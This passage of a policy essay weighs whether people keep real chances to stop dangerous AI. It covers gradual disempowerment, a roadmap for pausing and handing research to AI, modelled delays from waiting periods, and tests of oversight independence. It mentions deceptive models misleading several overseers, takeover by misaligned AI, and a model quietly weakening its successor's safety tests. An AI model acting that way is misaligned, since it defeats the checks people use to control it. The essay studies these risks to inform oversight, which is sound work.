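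Governments sometimes abandon expensive technology anyway. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear power stations. In March 2011, four days after the tsunami that hit Fukushima, it ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The owners had already paid for the reactors and wanted to keep running them. But Germany could buy electricity elsewhere, and its leaders weren't afraid of falling behind countries that kept their reactors open.

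### The same people and the same evidence

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say at several of the seven decision points. If they aren't willing to fall behind OpenAI when a training run starts, they probably won't be a few months later, when the model is ready for internal use.

The people who might overrule them mostly depend on information from the company. Directors, regulators and insurers may all read versions of the same risk report. Amodei has conceded that, however long such documents are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators are valuable here mainly because they can look for themselves. An evaluator who ran separate tests would add much more than one who only checked the company's reasoning.

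AI could make this problem worse. Suppose a company's managers, its directors and a regulator all ask copies of the same model whether a new system is safe. They may think they have received three opinions, but if the model is wrong or deceptive, all three will probably make the same mistake.

### Losing control without a decision

All of these arguments assume that there is a dangerous step to stop. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control permanently without any such step, even if no AI system seized power and AI capabilities improved gradually.

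The argument starts from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people influence even when they aren't voting or protesting. As AI replaces them, that influence shrinks. Each replacement may be a reasonable choice by a manager who wants better or cheaper work, and managers who refuse will lose business to those who don't.

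Elections could continue throughout this process. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft the text and explain what existing law means. Officials would keep their formal authority but lose the ability to use it independently.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution corrects a failing one, it can simply move the problem. For example, a government could tax AI companies and use the money to support people who had lost their jobs. Those people would then depend on the state, which would no longer depend on their work or taxes. Countries that live on oil revenue already show that a government can become less responsive when it doesn't need its citizens' money.

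*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also finds no single agent or defining event behind a gradual loss of control. It concludes that societies would have to manage much of the risk downstream, through how they integrate AI and meet people's needs. A law regulating training runs could miss most of the problem even if it took effect on time.

This is the most radical argument for a low count, but even if it is right, people would still make millions of decisions, each too small to seem worth fighting over. A legislature could also reserve certain jobs for humans, such as judging criminal cases or commanding troops. It might not do so early enough, since competing countries would be under pressure to automate the same jobs.

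### Drifting into a handoff

Something similar could happen inside a frontier company. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its writers present as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A rough draft of an alignment roadmap for the project considers a less fortunate situation, Greenblatt's Plan C, and gives the responsible company a lead of 1 to 12 months. The roadmap divides the takeoff into four phases:

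1. Preparation, which lasts until AI speeds up the labour that goes into AI research about threefold.
2. Mitigation and elicitation, when models are capable enough to be dangerous if they are scheming, but also very useful for safety work.
3. A pause in making models generally more capable, during which the company spends most of its lead on getting ready for a handoff.
4. The period after the handoff, when people in the company no longer need an overall strategy.

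The pause would normally start once models were capable enough for a handoff, even if nobody could trust them yet. At a minimum, they would be able to automate both AI research and safety research. The company would wait this long because better models can do more useful safety work during a pause of limited length. It would keep some of its lead in reserve so that the AI systems that took over could also proceed carefully.

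This approach leaves the company's leaders with two main decisions, when to pause and when to hand off, and both depend on recognising a level of capability, which could be difficult. Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold gain in March 2026, which would already be past the threefold mark, but the estimate is doubtful, so nobody can say with confidence whether the first phase is over.

The roadmap allows for an earlier pause if the company has an unusually large lead or can't control its models safely. It also discusses stopping altogether and letting competitors overtake, which would free all the company's resources for safety work and show governments that it is worried enough to give up its lead. But the roadmap describes this as very unlikely to be politically feasible inside a company, because chief executives will want to stay ahead.

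The roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, and it expects real companies to do much worse. It predicts that companies will probably go past the thresholds too quickly while insisting on keeping people involved. It expects the AI systems to then work too fast for those people to follow, so that control passes to the systems in practice without anyone having chosen it. The roadmap considers a planned handoff safer because the company would at least have checked beforehand whether the systems were ready.

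This forecast is an informed guess. It is believable because it requires nothing unusual, only that employees keep approving work they understand a little less each month. A company could reduce the danger by deciding now what evidence it would need before a handoff and by automatically stopping its research agents if reviewers fell too far behind.

### How much time a delay buys

A real decision can still change very little. Lifland's median estimate, from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, is that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

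The figure is so low mainly because other research continues. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* divides a company's research compute between experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. The first two can continue while a training run is delayed, and the next run can use whatever they discover. By contrast, the post estimates that a tenfold cut to all three would slow takeoff about sixfold, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

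Waiting periods do better because they affect every new generation of models. The table shows Lifland's median estimates and the delays to superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model.

| Wait before a new model may do capabilities research | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
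|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The gains are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two, far more than either wait would. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and so would probably require an agreement with China.

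These results come from one group's model, and the uncertainty is wide. Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The estimate also covers only when capabilities arrive, so it leaves out any safety work that Anthropic completes in the six weeks. Better protection for the weights could also slow down foreign competitors, because they would have less to steal.

The largest omission may be the effect on other people. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to adopt. Suppose the demonstration raised the chance of a compulsory 60-day wait by 5 percentage points. Since that wait would delay superintelligence by about 126 days, the demonstration would add about six days of delay on average, at least twice the direct effect. It could also make a compulsory wait less likely, if lawmakers concluded that companies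 were managing well enough without them.

### The case that the choices are real

Events in 2026 strongly suggest that people can intervene. Anthropic restricted a model in April, and the US government got three more models restricted or withdrawn in June. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own training in the autumn. In each case, someone either chose not to continue or was prevented from continuing.

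Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance. In his reading, *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only the feedback that makes each problem worse and largely ignores the opposition that job losses or visible accidents would create, so society in its scenario slides towards disaster without seriously fighting back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

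Jedlička adds that people react to expectations as well as events. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause the run that ruins it. Similarly, the belief that superintelligence is close could set off strikes, new political movements or emergency laws before it arrives. He calls such a break a "social singularity". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world.

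This is a fair criticism of scenarios that treat the public as passive. But Jedlička describes possible futures without estimating how likely they are. Some of the social forces on his list, such as lock-in, would make it harder to change course. Conflict could also push a government to build AI faster if it decided that its opponents were the greater danger.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to expect more decision points. They argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. For example, AI might find promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found better ways to run them. On this view, hospitals, employers and public agencies will make many of the important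 choices, long after a model is released.

Kapoor and colleagues think that many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove these obstacles. They also doubt that AI is close to doing AI research on its own. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. In their view, AI has improved rapidly on tasks with answers that are easy to check but has not kept up on open-ended work, and the gap is widening.

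If Kapoor and colleagues are right about open-ended research, people will keep choosing its direction for some time, and the handoff is further away than many forecasters think. Their broader argument is less reassuring about frontier companies. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and a company that uses its own model to design the next one doesn't need a hospital to change its procedures or a regulator to approve a trial. Slow adoption elsewhere could leave society with many choices while a few companies in California quickly pass the most dangerous decision points.

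The interventions of 2026 were also less independent than they seem. Those in April and June all responded to models' hacking abilities. The July attack on Hugging Face then helped change Amodei's mind and gave supporters of a legal kill switch their best example. The handful of companies and agencies that acted were therefore mostly reacting to two closely related signals. Because both concerned hacking, a model that quietly weakened its successor's safety tests might not trigger any of the same responses.

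### Evidence that could settle it

A stop is the strongest evidence of a real decision point when the person in charge opposed it. The June order against Anthropic was such a case, because the company disagreed and still had to switch off its models. There is no comparable case for a training run or for internal use. If a board, an evaluator's report or a regulator stopped one of those against a chief executive's wishes, that would be good evidence that these decision points are real.

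The argument from rivalry would also look weaker if a rival released a much better model before January and Anthropic still extended its delay to meet its own standard, and stronger if Anthropic instead resumed at once without having met that standard.

Internal records could show whether each step is still a separate decision. For each new model, a company could record when it approved the model for use in research, who approved it, and what result would have led them to refuse. An evaluator could compare the approval date with the usage logs. If employees had already relied on the model for weeks before that date, the approval was only a formality.

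An evaluator could test independence directly by planting 100 problems in a company's research and recording which ones its safety team and an outside reviewer each found. Suppose each found 20. If they worked independently, about 4 problems would appear on both lists, and together they would have caught about 36. If the two lists were identical, the outside reviewer would have added nothing. Repeating the test with each generation of models would show whether the company's checks were becoming more alike as more reviewers came to rely on AI.
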